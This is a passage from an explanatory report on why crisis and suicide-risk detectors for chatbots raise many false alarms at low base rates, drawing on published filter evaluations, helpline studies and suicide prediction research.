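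As the condition gets rarer, the number of true flags falls in proportion to its prevalence, p. The number of false flags hardly changes, because they come from people without the condition, who already make up nearly the whole population.

The rule is easier to use in one's head when it is written in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged person is at risk equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). In the ASQ study, this ratio was about 15 for medical patients and just under 3 for psychiatric patients, so a positive screen was much stronger evidence of risk in a medical patient. The PPV was still higher among psychiatric patients because nearly half of them were at risk.

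Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, brought this point into psychological testing and applied it to rare outcomes such as suicide. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that they had noticed their colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as its predictive accuracy. They also proposed the demanding criterion that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would.

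### A million ChatGPT users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.05% of messages show signs of suicide risk, and that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These categories overlap, and OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods and its users change.

The rare disease in OpenAI's comparison affects one person in 10,000. Among 10,000 people, a test with 99.9% sensitivity and specificity would flag the one sick person and about ten healthy ones.

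For a detector with published accuracy figures, one can turn to Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*. They tested a filter from the health technology company Verily on single messages, half of which described a crisis. It had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. If it were equally accurate for each of OpenAI's categories, a million users or messages would produce these flags:

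| What the detector looks for | Base rate | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,485 | 7,988 | 16% |
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 693 | 7,994 | 8% |
| Messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 495 | 7,996 | 6% |
| Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 99 | 7,999 | 1% |

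In the first row, about five of every six flagged users would not be at risk. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026. If the 0.15% rate still held, the detector would correctly flag about 1.3 million people a week and wrongly flag about 7.2 million.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of how Verily's filter would perform in ChatGPT. They assume that accuracy measured on messages holds for users. The filter also screens for eight kinds of crisis, including abuse and substance misuse, which together must be more common than suicidal planning alone. The 0.15% figure is the rate of signs in text, and an interviewer would probably find a larger share of users to be suicidal.

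On a second set of messages, from a dataset published by NVIDIA, the filter's sensitivity stayed at 98.2% but its specificity fell to 85.9%. At a base rate of 0.15%, it would raise about 141,000 false alarms per million users, and its PPV would be about 1%. The 13-percentage-point fall in specificity multiplies the number of false alarms by nearly 18.

Nelson and colleagues made their own projections for base rates between 0.5% and 5%. The table shows these alongside the PPV they observed in their test sets and a calculation for a base rate of 0.15%.

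| Base rate | PPV with accuracy from Verily's messages | PPV with accuracy from NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test sets) | 99% | 88% |
| 5% | 87% | 27% |
| 2% | 72% | 12% |
| 1% | 56% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 38% | 3% |
| 0.15% | 16% | 1% |

Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best detectors will produce many false alarms in low-prevalence settings, and that people need to check the flags. From the first row alone, false alarms would seem a minor problem. A rate of 2% or 5% might suit a service for people who already have mental health problems, where the filter might do well.

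### What would make the alarms more trustworthy

Better sensitivity would hardly raise the PPV, which would still be about 16% if the filter caught all 1,500 users at risk instead of 1,485. Specificity would have to rise to 99.85% for half of the flags to be correct, and to about 99.98% for nine in ten to be correct.

A test set with 900 harmless messages, such as Verily's, is too small to show whether a detector is that good. The filter wrongly flagged seven of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval for specificity of 98.4% to 99.6%. At a base rate of 0.15%, the PPV could be anywhere from 9% to 27%. Even if the filter had flagged none of the 900, a false-alarm rate of one in 300 would still be plausible, and at that rate the PPV would be only about 31%.

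Nelson and colleagues also tested OpenAI's moderation model for comparison, and it flagged only one of the 900. They projected a PPV of 68% at a base rate of 0.5%, with a confidence interval from 30% to 95%. But the model's sensitivity was only 42%, partly because OpenAI had not designed it for all of the crises in the test. On NVIDIA's messages, its specificity was 90%, and the projected PPV at the same base rate fell to 4%.

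Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is almost useless at these base rates. In the example, Verily's filter would make 8,003 errors per million users (15 missed cases and 7,988 false alarms), so it would be right 99.2% of the time. A detector that never flagged anyone would make 1,500 errors and be right 99.85% of the time. Taken literally, Meehl and Rosen's criterion would favor the detector that flags no one. But missing a suicidal user is a much worse error than showing someone an unneeded helpline number, and accuracy counts the two equally. A company that advertises 99% accuracy for a rare condition has therefore said very little about how useful its detector is.

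Negative predictive value also makes detectors look better than they are. Among the users whom Verily's filter did not flag, 99.998% would not be at risk, but a detector that never flagged anyone would score 99.85%.

A second check on the flagged users can help a great deal, even if it is less accurate than the filter, because the base rate among them is much higher than in the whole population (16% instead of 0.15% in the first example). Suppose human reviewers examine all 9,473 flags in that example with 90% sensitivity and specificity. They confirm 1,337 of the 1,485 true flags and about 799 of the 7,988 false ones, which raises the PPV from 16% to 63% but misses another 148 cases. The reviewers' errors must also be largely independent of the filter's, because reviewers who misread the same song lyrics as the filter would remove few of its false alarms.

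### Messages, conversations and people

All of this assumes that the detector checks each user once. If it checks every message, false alarms accumulate. At a specificity of 99.2% per message, the probability of at least one false flag among 100 harmless messages is 1 − 0.992^100, or 55%, if the errors are independent, and lower if they cluster. The table shows the effect of clustering when each person sends 100 messages in a week, the detector catches 99% of people at risk, and the base rate is 0.15%.

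| How the errors fall | Users not at risk who get at least one flag | PPV per user |
|---|---|---|
| The same few users trigger all the errors, on every message | 0.8% | 16% |
| Each user has ten conversations of ten messages; errors are identical within a conversation and independent between conversations | 7.7% | 2% |
| Every message is independent | 55% | 0.3% |

The detector's accuracy per message is the same in all three rows. A developer who publishes only that figure leaves the PPV per user uncertain by a factor of more than 50. The only way to narrow that range is to run the detector on users' whole histories and count users rather than messages.

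If errors were independent, requiring three flags in 100 messages before the system acts would reduce the share of users wrongly picked out from 55% to about 5%. But this rule would miss a person who mentions suicide once and then changes the subject, and it would usually still pick out a novelist whose chapter triggers a flag in every message.

Sensitivity also depends on whether researchers count messages or people. Suppose eleven users are at risk. One writes 40 messages about wanting to die, and the other ten write one each. A detector that catches 39 of the first user's messages and none from the other ten has a sensitivity of 78% per message (39 of 50) but 9% per person (1 of 11). Counting by message gives more weight to users who write more, and there is no reason to think that they are the people in most danger.

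Research on health records has the same difficulty with clinic visits. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of models that estimate a patient's future risk. Forty-nine of the models and validation tests used data that could include several visits by the same person, and for 24 of these the researchers reported sample sizes only by visit. In some studies, a visit counts as a case if the patient died by suicide within 90 days, so a patient who came every two weeks before dying can appear as six or more cases. Seyedsalehi and colleagues say they know of no evaluation of how much this double counting distorts estimates of accuracy.

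### Errors in the base rate itself

PPV depends on the base rate, but a company has to estimate the base rate with some kind of detector, and that detector raises false alarms too. The formula for correcting a labelled rate, which epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen correction, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that OpenAI's 0.15% is simply the share of users its measuring system flagged, and that the system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The true rate would be:

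(0.0015 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0005 / 0.899 ≈ 0.06%

Out of every million users, the system would flag 1,500, and about 1,000 of those flags would be false alarms. About 560 users would actually be at risk, including some the system would miss.

With a specificity of 99.99%, the corrected rate would be 0.16%, slightly above OpenAI's published estimate. At 99.85% it would be zero, since false alarms alone would account for every flag. The true rate could therefore be anywhere in this range, depending on a difference in specificity of 0.14 percentage points. Low sensitivity would raise the corrected rate. With a specificity of 99.99%, it would be 0.28% if the system caught only half of the cases.

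OpenAI did not publish a sensitivity or specificity with its estimates or say whether it had corrected them, so outsiders cannot tell which of these cases applies. The numbers above are hypothetical, but they show how much the small measurement differences the company warned about could matter.

If the true rate were 0.06% instead of 0.15%, the correction would also lower the PPV of Verily's filter in the earlier example from 16% to about 6%.

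Comparisons over time are just as unreliable. Suppose the true rate stays at 0.056% while the company improves the specificity of its measuring system from 99.90% to 99.95%. The flagged share falls from 0.15% to 0.10%. The company could then report that a third fewer users were showing signs of suicidal planning, although nothing about the users had changed. Similarly, the flagged share could rise after an update that made the system flag users more readily.

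### What happened with suicide prediction models

Psychiatrists have debated for years about false alarms from software that searches health records for patients likely to attempt or die by suicide. These models predict later behaviour, which is harder than recognizing a statement of intent in a message. The evidence on them is still useful because researchers have tested them on millions of people and assessed how informative a positive result was.

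*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies, with more than 14 million participants. Most had good overall accuracy, with scores of 0.80 or more. For suicide deaths, most models had a PPV of 1% or less.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 53 newer studies. In those that followed a whole group of patients, the models identified 45% of the people who died by suicide, with a specificity of 95%. The PPV was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm that led to hospital treatment. An earlier review of traditional risk scales, *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues), found a pooled PPV for suicide of 5.5%. This suggests that machine learning brought little improvement, although the PPVs are hard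 to compare because the studies covered different populations.

Two studies in the newer review show how a PPV can mislead. One tested a model for self-harm on records from 600 children treated in US emergency departments, 47% of whom were cases because of how the researchers selected them. The other tested a model for suicide on 126,800 veterans treated as psychiatric inpatients, about 0.1% of whom died by suicide within 180 days. The models had similar likelihood ratios, 10.4 and 12.3, but their PPVs were 90% and 1.6%. The veterans' model was slightly better by likelihood ratio, which does not depend on the base rate, but would rank far behind by PPV.

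Spittal and colleagues also calculated what a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, about the best of their pooled results, would achieve in different groups over one year:

| Outcome and group | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Self-harm in the general population | 1.5% | 13% |
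| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Spittal and colleagues point out that a prediction about the next day or month would be more useful to a clinician than one about the next year, but the base rate is lower over a shorter period. Self-harm follows 6.5% of psychiatric discharges within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks, so even a model with a likelihood ratio of 20, twice that of the models in the review, would have a PPV of 30% over four weeks. Chatbot companies face an extreme version of this problem because they want to know who is in danger today.

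Verily's filter looks much stronger than the suicide prediction models on Verily's own test messages, with a likelihood ratio of about 124. However, recognizing a crisis that someone has described is easier than predicting a suicide. On NVIDIA's messages, the filter's ratio was 7, which is within the range of the prediction models.

PPV also depends on what counts as a correct alarm. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* followed the patients with the highest 5% of risk scores after a mental health visit. Over the next 90 days, 5.4% of them made a suicide attempt and 0.26% killed themselves. An alarm was therefore correct for about one patient in 19 if the target was a suicide attempt, and one in 385 if it was death by suicide. Raising the threshold increases PPV, but the model then catches fewer attempts. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal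 predictors*, the best model for suicide attempts after such visits had a PPV of 11% when it flagged only the top 1%, but it caught just 18% of attempts, compared with 43% for the top 5% in the other study.

Researchers disagree about what follows from such figures. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* summarizes the objection that acting on them would expose many patients to intrusion or coercion even though they will never die by suicide. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

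Seyedsalehi and Fazel reply in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024) that a PPV means little unless we know what happens to the people flagged. If a flag does them no harm and the help it brings has other benefits, a low PPV may not be a problem. They cite an economic analysis of primary care in the United States, which assumed a specificity of 95%. It found that safety planning with follow-up phone calls was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, or at least 0.07% would die by it. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, the thresholds were 1.7% and 0.2%. Many of the models that critics call useless would meet these thresholds.

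Spittal and colleagues answer that such models still miss more than half of the cases, and that many of the people missed could have benefited from the same help. They would rather fully assess every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm. Their argument is good for a hospital, where the group is small and already at high risk, but a chatbot company cannot interview 900 million people a week and needs some way of choosing whom to interview.

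The harm done by false alarms depends on what a chatbot does when it flags someone. With a positive predictive value (PPV) of 16%, only about one in six flagged users would be at risk. If the company showed them all a helpline banner, the other five could ignore it. If it messaged a relative of each user instead, about five in six families would receive alarming news about someone who was not at risk.

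## Why does accuracy change from one test set to another?

The same Verily filter wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless messages in one test set and 14.1% in another. Sensitivity and specificity depend on which cases and non-cases the researchers included, as well as on the detector. Projecting PPV means assuming that both are fixed properties of the detector.

### Easy cases and easy non-cases

The physicians Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem, now called spectrum bias, in 1978. They warned that a diagnostic test may look better than it is unless a study includes a broad enough range of people both with and without the disease. Obvious cases raise sensitivity because advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease, and non-cases who look nothing like cases raise specificity because the test is unlikely to mistake them for cases. Their examples were carcinoembryonic antigen,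 a blood protein that doctors had hoped would reveal cancer, and nitro-blue tetrazolium, a test for bacterial infection. Both seemed promising at first but later disappointed doctors, which Ransohoff and Feinstein thought better studies might have prevented.

The arithmetic is simple. A detector's overall sensitivity is the average of its sensitivities for each kind of case, weighted by how common each kind is in the test set, and specificity works the same way for non-cases. In this invented example, one detector takes two tests:

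| Kind of message | Share the detector flags | Test set A | Test set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit suicidal intent | 99% | 90% of cases | 50% of cases |
| Indirect hint of suicidal intent | 60% | 10% of cases | 50% of cases |
| Question about a bill | 0.2% | All non-cases | 50% of non-cases |
| Grief, fiction or a past crisis | 15% | None | 50% of non-cases |
| Measured sensitivity | | 95.1% | 79.5% |
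| Measured specificity | | 99.8% | 92.4% |

Researchers often end up with a test set like A because they collect cases and non-cases separately, which epidemiologists call a case-control design. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text, explains that such studies do not start with people whose status is unknown. These studies therefore tend to include people whose status is more clear-cut than that of patients in a clinic.

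In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests and concluded that studies with design flaws may overestimate accuracy, particularly if their patients are unrepresentative. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) also examined the effects of study design, using meta-analyses of at least ten studies each. Accuracy was highest in studies that compared severe cases with healthy people, though that estimate was very imprecise.

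Thombs and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that studies of depression screening often include people who already have a diagnosis or are in treatment. Screening is meant to find people whom nobody has recognised yet, and they may be harder to detect. Likewise, most of the at-risk patients in the ASQ study were already psychiatric patients. The ASQ's specificity was much lower among psychiatric patients than among medical patients because the psychiatric patients who were not at risk were harder to tell apart from those who were.

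Some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect", because accuracy differs between groups even when nobody has made a mistake. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains that many conditions lie on a continuum, so sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratios usually vary with how common a condition is and how its severity is distributed. Suicidal thinking, for example, ranges from a passing wish not to wake up to a detailed plan. A likelihood ratio measured on a test set that is half crisis messages may not hold where one user in 700 is at risk, even though its formula does not include the base rate.

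### One filter on two test sets

Nearly every test set for chatbots has a case-control design, because developers write or collect crisis messages and then harmless ones. Nelson and colleagues used language models to write 900 of each for Verily's filter. The crisis messages included 100 for each of eight kinds of crisis and 100 in a mixed group. About 91% of them stated the danger explicitly, and 9% were ambiguous. The harmless messages were about topics such as appointments, insurance and billing, test results, and diet.

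Two clinicians labelled all 1,800 messages and agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.99), which suggests that very few messages were borderline.

So few of the crisis messages were ambiguous that a detector could have missed all of those and still reached a sensitivity of 91%. Verily's filter missed only nine crisis messages. Even if all nine were ambiguous, it caught about 89% of the 80 or so ambiguous ones. The harmless messages are a bigger problem. They may be a fair sample of what patients send to a health service, but we can't tell from them how the filter would classify a widow's account of her husband's death.

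The second test set came from NVIDIA, the chipmaker, and contained 794 messages related to mental health, half of them crises. Nelson and colleagues ran three detectors on both sets:

| Detector | Sensitivity, Verily's messages | Sensitivity, NVIDIA's messages | Specificity, Verily's messages | Specificity, NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 99.0% | 98.2% | 99.2% | 85.9% |
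| OpenAI's moderation model | 41.9% | 88.2% | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA's guardrail | 75.9% | 90.7% | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The first two detectors raised more false alarms on the second test set than on the first, perhaps because the harmless messages in NVIDIA's set were harder to classify. But NVIDIA's own guardrail raised fewer false alarms on the second set. Nelson and colleagues note that this set included messages used to train the guardrail, which could explain its better results there.

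Several other things changed between the two sets, and any of them could affect the results:

- **The target condition.** The first set included abuse, neglect, eating disorders and substance misuse, while the second covered only suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's model caught anywhere from 10% to 92% of the first set's crises, depending on the type. Its rise from 41.9% to 88.2% probably reflects the narrower target more than easier messages.
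- **The writing.** Language models wrote the first set and people wrote the second, in which messages were longer on average.
- **The labels.** NVIDIA's messages came with labels, and the reviewing clinicians changed 55 of them (6.9%). Mistakes that they left in place would count against any detector.
- **The filter's own history.** Verily's team used the first set in developing the filter, so it may have fitted those messages unusually well.

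The 13-point fall in specificity is therefore real, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the different non-cases. An experiment that kept the same crisis messages and changed only the harmless ones would better isolate their effect.

### Test sets made of failures

Developers can also make a test set too hard. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests that the company built around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. On the test with conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model gave acceptable replies 27.3% of the time, and the October version 92.6%. On the test for users with self-harm intent, the score rose from 87.4% to 93.3%.

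These scores measure the quality of the models' replies, not whether the models detected users at risk. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so they do not mean that the August model mishandled 73% of its conversations with psychotic users.

Comparing versions also requires care, because a test set made of the old model's failures leaves out the situations that only the new model mishandles. Suppose that two versions each mishandle 100 out of 10,000 situations, and that they have only ten of these in common. On a test made of the first version's 100 failures, the first version would score 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally good overall. OpenAI's October model may well have been a large improvement, but a test of this kind would tend to exaggerate it.

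Hard test sets are still useful for finding weaknesses, especially alongside an easier set. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, tested an open-source suicide-prevention classifier on both kinds. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples and a sensitivity of about 89% on a smaller handmade set of indirect and coded cases. F1 is high only if sensitivity and PPV are both high. The result on the handmade set is more useful to a buyer who wants to know which people the classifier is likely to miss.

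### Harmless messages that resemble a crisis

False alarms are most likely when a harmless message contains the same words as a dangerous one. People mention suicide when they describe an attempt they survived years ago, grieve for a brother who died by suicide, write a novel or worry about a friend. Figures of speech such as "drowning in work" can also cause false alarms.

For *MindGuard* (2026), Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues at Sword Health, a digital health company, built a test set with many such non-cases. They wanted a classifier that could tell ordinary therapy talk from an emergency. Their "safe" category includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma without current risk, and metaphors. Ten clinical psychologists played patients in 25-minute conversations with a therapy chatbot, and three others labelled each user message without seeing the chatbot's reply. Of the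 1,134 user messages in the 67 labelled conversations, about 42 (3.7%) indicated a risk of self-harm or of harm to others.

Farinhas and colleagues compared classifiers by setting each one's threshold to catch 90% or 95% of the unsafe messages and then counting false alarms:

| Classifier | False-alarm rate at 90% sensitivity | False-alarm rate at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard, larger version | 3.1% | 5.4% |
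| Llama Guard 3, larger version (Meta) | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version (OpenAI) | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, smaller version | 71.3% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 82.2% | 93.1% |

MindGuard and the larger Llama Guard have almost the same AUC (0.982 and 0.970), yet at 90% sensitivity MindGuard raises fewer than half as many false alarms. An AUC averages over all thresholds, including many no company would use. The exact false-alarm rates are uncertain because the test set has only 42 unsafe messages, so two or three of them determine the threshold for 95% sensitivity. MindGuard also had an advantage because Farinhas and colleagues trained it on their own definitions of risk and gave those definitions to the other classifiers only as instructions.

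A test set's definition of risk affects accuracy as much as its messages do. In MindGuard's training data, passive suicidal thoughts count as safe if the person also has strong reasons to live. The ASQ would count a wish to be dead as a positive screen regardless of the patient's reasons to live. If a mother sometimes wishes she were dead but would never leave her children, flagging her could count as a false alarm in one study, while not flagging her could count as a missed case in another.

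A detector of present danger should not flag every mention of an old suicide attempt, but such attempts are among the best indicators of future risk. Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, therefore label past and ongoing crises separately. The models they tested often confused the two. For example, one user said that her ex "was abusing" her. The abuse had not ended, but every model shown for this example classified it as past. All of them also missed the history behind "I'm officially 100 days clean today."

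These studies pay much less attention to fiction and to users worried about a friend. Both rarely come up in simulated therapy. Byun and colleagues told the models to ignore hypothetical remarks and other people's crises, but didn't report how well the models did so. A German helpline study, *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring*, left out everyone who had contacted the service about someone else, which makes sense for a study of users' own risk. But novelists and worried friends are probably a large source of false alarms for a general-purpose chatbot, and these studies provide almost no data on them.

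### Single messages and whole conversations

A change in the unit of analysis can alter accuracy even more than a change in the messages. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested another Sword Health system on three kinds of material. A small classifier reads the conversation so far, and a reasoning model then checks anything it flags. The conversations came from language models playing patients, and psychologists labelled them. Areias and colleagues also published results for each user message in those conversations:

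| Test material | Unit | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's messages | Message | 88% | 98% |
| Mental health posts from Reddit | Post | 88% | 94% |
| Simulated conversations | Conversation | 92% | 85% |
| The same simulated conversations | User message | 57% | 96% |

The last two rows show the same system on the same conversations, scored by message in one and by conversation in the other. A conversation counts as detected if the system flags at least one message in it, so the system can miss many unsafe messages and still detect 92% of unsafe conversations. A single false alarm is also enough to flag a safe conversation, so specificity falls from 96% per message to 85% per conversation. The lower sensitivity per message matters less if the system flags the first sign of danger and misses only later ones. However, the system's first flag was on average about two turns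 away from the psychologists' first flag, although it came no later than theirs in at least half of the conversations.

The benefit of the second check also depended on the test set. It cut the false-alarm rate from 10.0% to 1.6% on NVIDIA's messages, but only from 7.5% to 5.9% on the Reddit posts. Sensitivity fell by about one percentage point on both.

Byun and colleagues studied when risk becomes visible by having GPT-5 turn Reddit posts into 600 conversations, with the crisis emerging early, midway or late. Mental health professionals then marked the first ambiguous hint (the alert) and the first message that made the crisis explicit (the confirmation). The scores below are F1 scores out of 100.

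| Model | Right label in the right message | Right labels for the conversation | Right labels, explicit crises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.9 | 70.1 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.1 | 68.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.9 | 67.0 | 73.3 |

All three models did best when they only had to recognise explicit crises and worst when they had to find the right moment. They date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The scoring is also stricter than a yes-or-no flag needs. In one example, a user mentioned wounds without explaining them, and several models labelled this as self-harm before the user had said so. Byun and colleagues counted that as an error because the correct label was still "alert", but it would have been correct for a product that only had to decide whether to respond.

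F1 also doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, found 65% of the labelled crises at the right message, more than any other model. But it had one of the lowest F1 scores (33.0) because it flagged 24.5% of the messages in which the professionals had found nothing. Its F1 and sensitivity imply that about 22% of its labels were correct.

Evidence is mixed on how much conversation history helps a detector. For *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide and asked more than 40 language models to sort them into six risk classes. When the models saw only the suspicious message, GPT-5's F1 fell from 72.0 to 69.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76.4 to 73.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that context is essential, but a few models did better without it, including Qwen3-32B, whose F1 rose from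 62.5 to 67.9. Some models probably make poor use of long group chats with several speakers.

Their other experiment gives better evidence that context matters. They showed eight models the first 30% of each conversation, then 50%, and so on. The models recognised irrelevant conversations almost at once, but they recognised most suicide attempts only after seeing most of the conversation. A test that always supplies the whole transcript would therefore overstate how well a detector could warn in time.

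The Telegram data also suggest that Verily's share of explicit cases may be unusually high. In an analysis of selected signal words, 37.6% of the high-risk conversations contained only implicit ones, such as metaphors or words that sound like other words. These Telegram groups may use more coded language than chatbot users do, but a test set with 9% ambiguous cases would still be a poor guide to a model's accuracy on their conversations.

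Wang and colleagues introduced a spectrum problem when they used 17 language models to label conversations. They kept a conversation only if the models reached a weighted two-thirds majority, and left the other 36.1%, which are likely to be the hardest, out of training and testing. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* deliberately did something similar to show how spectrum bias works, removing 241 borderline blood samples out of 856 and evaluating Covid antibody tests on the clear-cut remainder.

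### Real helplines, severity and language

Helpline conversations avoid some of these problems because they come from real people in distress. Callers who are not suicidal are often upset too, so the non-cases are hard to tell from the cases.

The German study compared an older open model, Mixtral, with four counsellors on 100 krisenchat transcripts, 25 from each of four risk levels. With the simplest prompt, Mixtral found 67% of the chats in which the counsellors saw suicidal thoughts and raised no false alarms. But it found only 23% of suicide plans and 24% of past attempts. For hopelessness, its sensitivity was 88% but its specificity was only 10%, so it reported hopelessness in nine out of ten chats in which the counsellors had found none. A model that treats unhappiness as hopelessness is nearly useless on a helpline where almost everyone sounds unhappy. Current models are far more capable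 than Mixtral, so the exact figures are out of date.

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger reference standard. Operators at Lebanon's national suicide prevention line asked callers questions from the Columbia scale and recorded their responses, so the labels were based on callers' own answers. Ma and colleagues trained language models on transcripts of the calls in Arabic and in English translation. The test set for high risk, meaning thoughts of suicide with a method, an intention or a plan, had 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk.

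In Arabic, the best model found 12 of the 18 at-risk calls and raised three false alarms. In English translation, the best model found 16 and raised six. The difference may be chance, because with so few cases the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity are wide, at 44% to 84% for Arabic and 67% to 97% for English. The two results also come from different models. Llama, a general-purpose model, found 10 calls in Arabic and 16 in English, whereas AceGPT, which was trained specially for Arabic, found 12 in both. Translation seems to have helped Llama and made no difference to AceGPT, though this comparison also depends on only a few calls.

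Detecting risk in these calls may also have been easier than detecting it in conversations with a chatbot. Operators ask about suicide during the call, so many transcripts probably contain the caller's direct answers. Ma and colleagues also limited the test to calls of five to ten minutes that they could match to a clear record of the operator's assessment. They started with 987 transcripts and could use 297 for the high-risk analysis.

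In both languages, the best models were better at picking out high-risk calls than calls with milder suicidal thoughts. Ma and colleagues suggest that people describe a plan in direct language, while a vague wish to be dead sounds much like general distress. *MHDash* (2026) likewise found that most missed cases were moderate risk. But models can miss severe cases too. In the same study, two smaller models trained for the task caught 87% and 90% of suicidal thoughts but none of the suicide attempts. Among six models that Wang and colleagues compared in detail, accuracy on attempts ranged from 45% to 82%, although overall accuracy ranged only from 71% to 76%. Some of these errors would not matter in practice, because a model that mistakes an attempt for suicidal thoughts has still detected danger.

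A range of sensitivities can also combine results from quite different tasks. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) tested a monitor called ASTRA on 100 therapy conversations written by clinicians, who were asked to make half of the risks subtle. In the second half of the test, sensitivity ranged from 55% to 100% across ASTRA's eight categories. It was lowest for rude or otherwise inappropriate remarks by the AI therapist, where ASTRA caught six of 11. Across both halves, ASTRA caught all 21 cases of users expressing thoughts of self-harm, with no false alarms, but with so few cases the true sensitivity could be as low as 84%. The clinicians also wrote the conversations to illustrate named categories, so even their subtle cases may be clearer than those of real users.

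### What studies should report

A single sensitivity and specificity describe a model's accuracy on one mix of people and messages, and readers cannot use them to calculate its accuracy on another. They could if the study reported results separately for each kind of case and non-case. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* notes that the STARD initiative, which sets reporting standards for diagnostic studies, endorses reporting how accuracy varies between subgroups.

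Researchers should break down a risk detector's sensitivity by how explicit the message is and, separately, by how severe the danger is, since a person may hint at a plan or state a passing thought outright. They should report specificity for each type of non-case, listing past crises, grief, fiction, concern for others and ordinary therapy talk apart from unrelated requests. They should give both measures separately for each language, and say how many difficult items they left out and why.

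Each of these groups needs enough messages to measure the detector's accuracy on it. If a detector catches 72 of 80 ambiguous messages, its sensitivity for them is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 81% to 95%. Splitting those 80 messages further by severity and language would leave too few in each subgroup for a useful estimate.

Random sampling alone will not produce enough hard non-cases. Suppose that the detector in the invented example works in a general-purpose chatbot, where 99% of harmless messages are clearly unrelated to a crisis, such as questions about a bill, and 1% are hard non-cases that involve grief, fiction or a past crisis. Its false-alarm rate would be 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 15%, or about 0.35%, and the hard non-cases would cause 43% of the false alarms. A random sample of 1,000 harmless messages would include only about ten hard non-cases. Researchers can instead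 collect several hundred, publish the false-alarm rate for them separately, and then weight that rate by how often such messages occur in the product to estimate the overall rate.

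## What have clinical tests of chatbots found?

The accuracy figures so far come mostly from classifiers. Researchers also test whole chatbots by presenting the case of a person at risk and grading the reply. In these tests, newer chatbots usually do much better than those of 2024. Many of the remaining failures happen after the chatbot has detected the danger. It may express concern but never ask about suicide, or it may not give a crisis number. Hardly any of these tests involve real users, so they do not show how many people at risk a chatbot misses in ordinary use.

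### Written questions and messages

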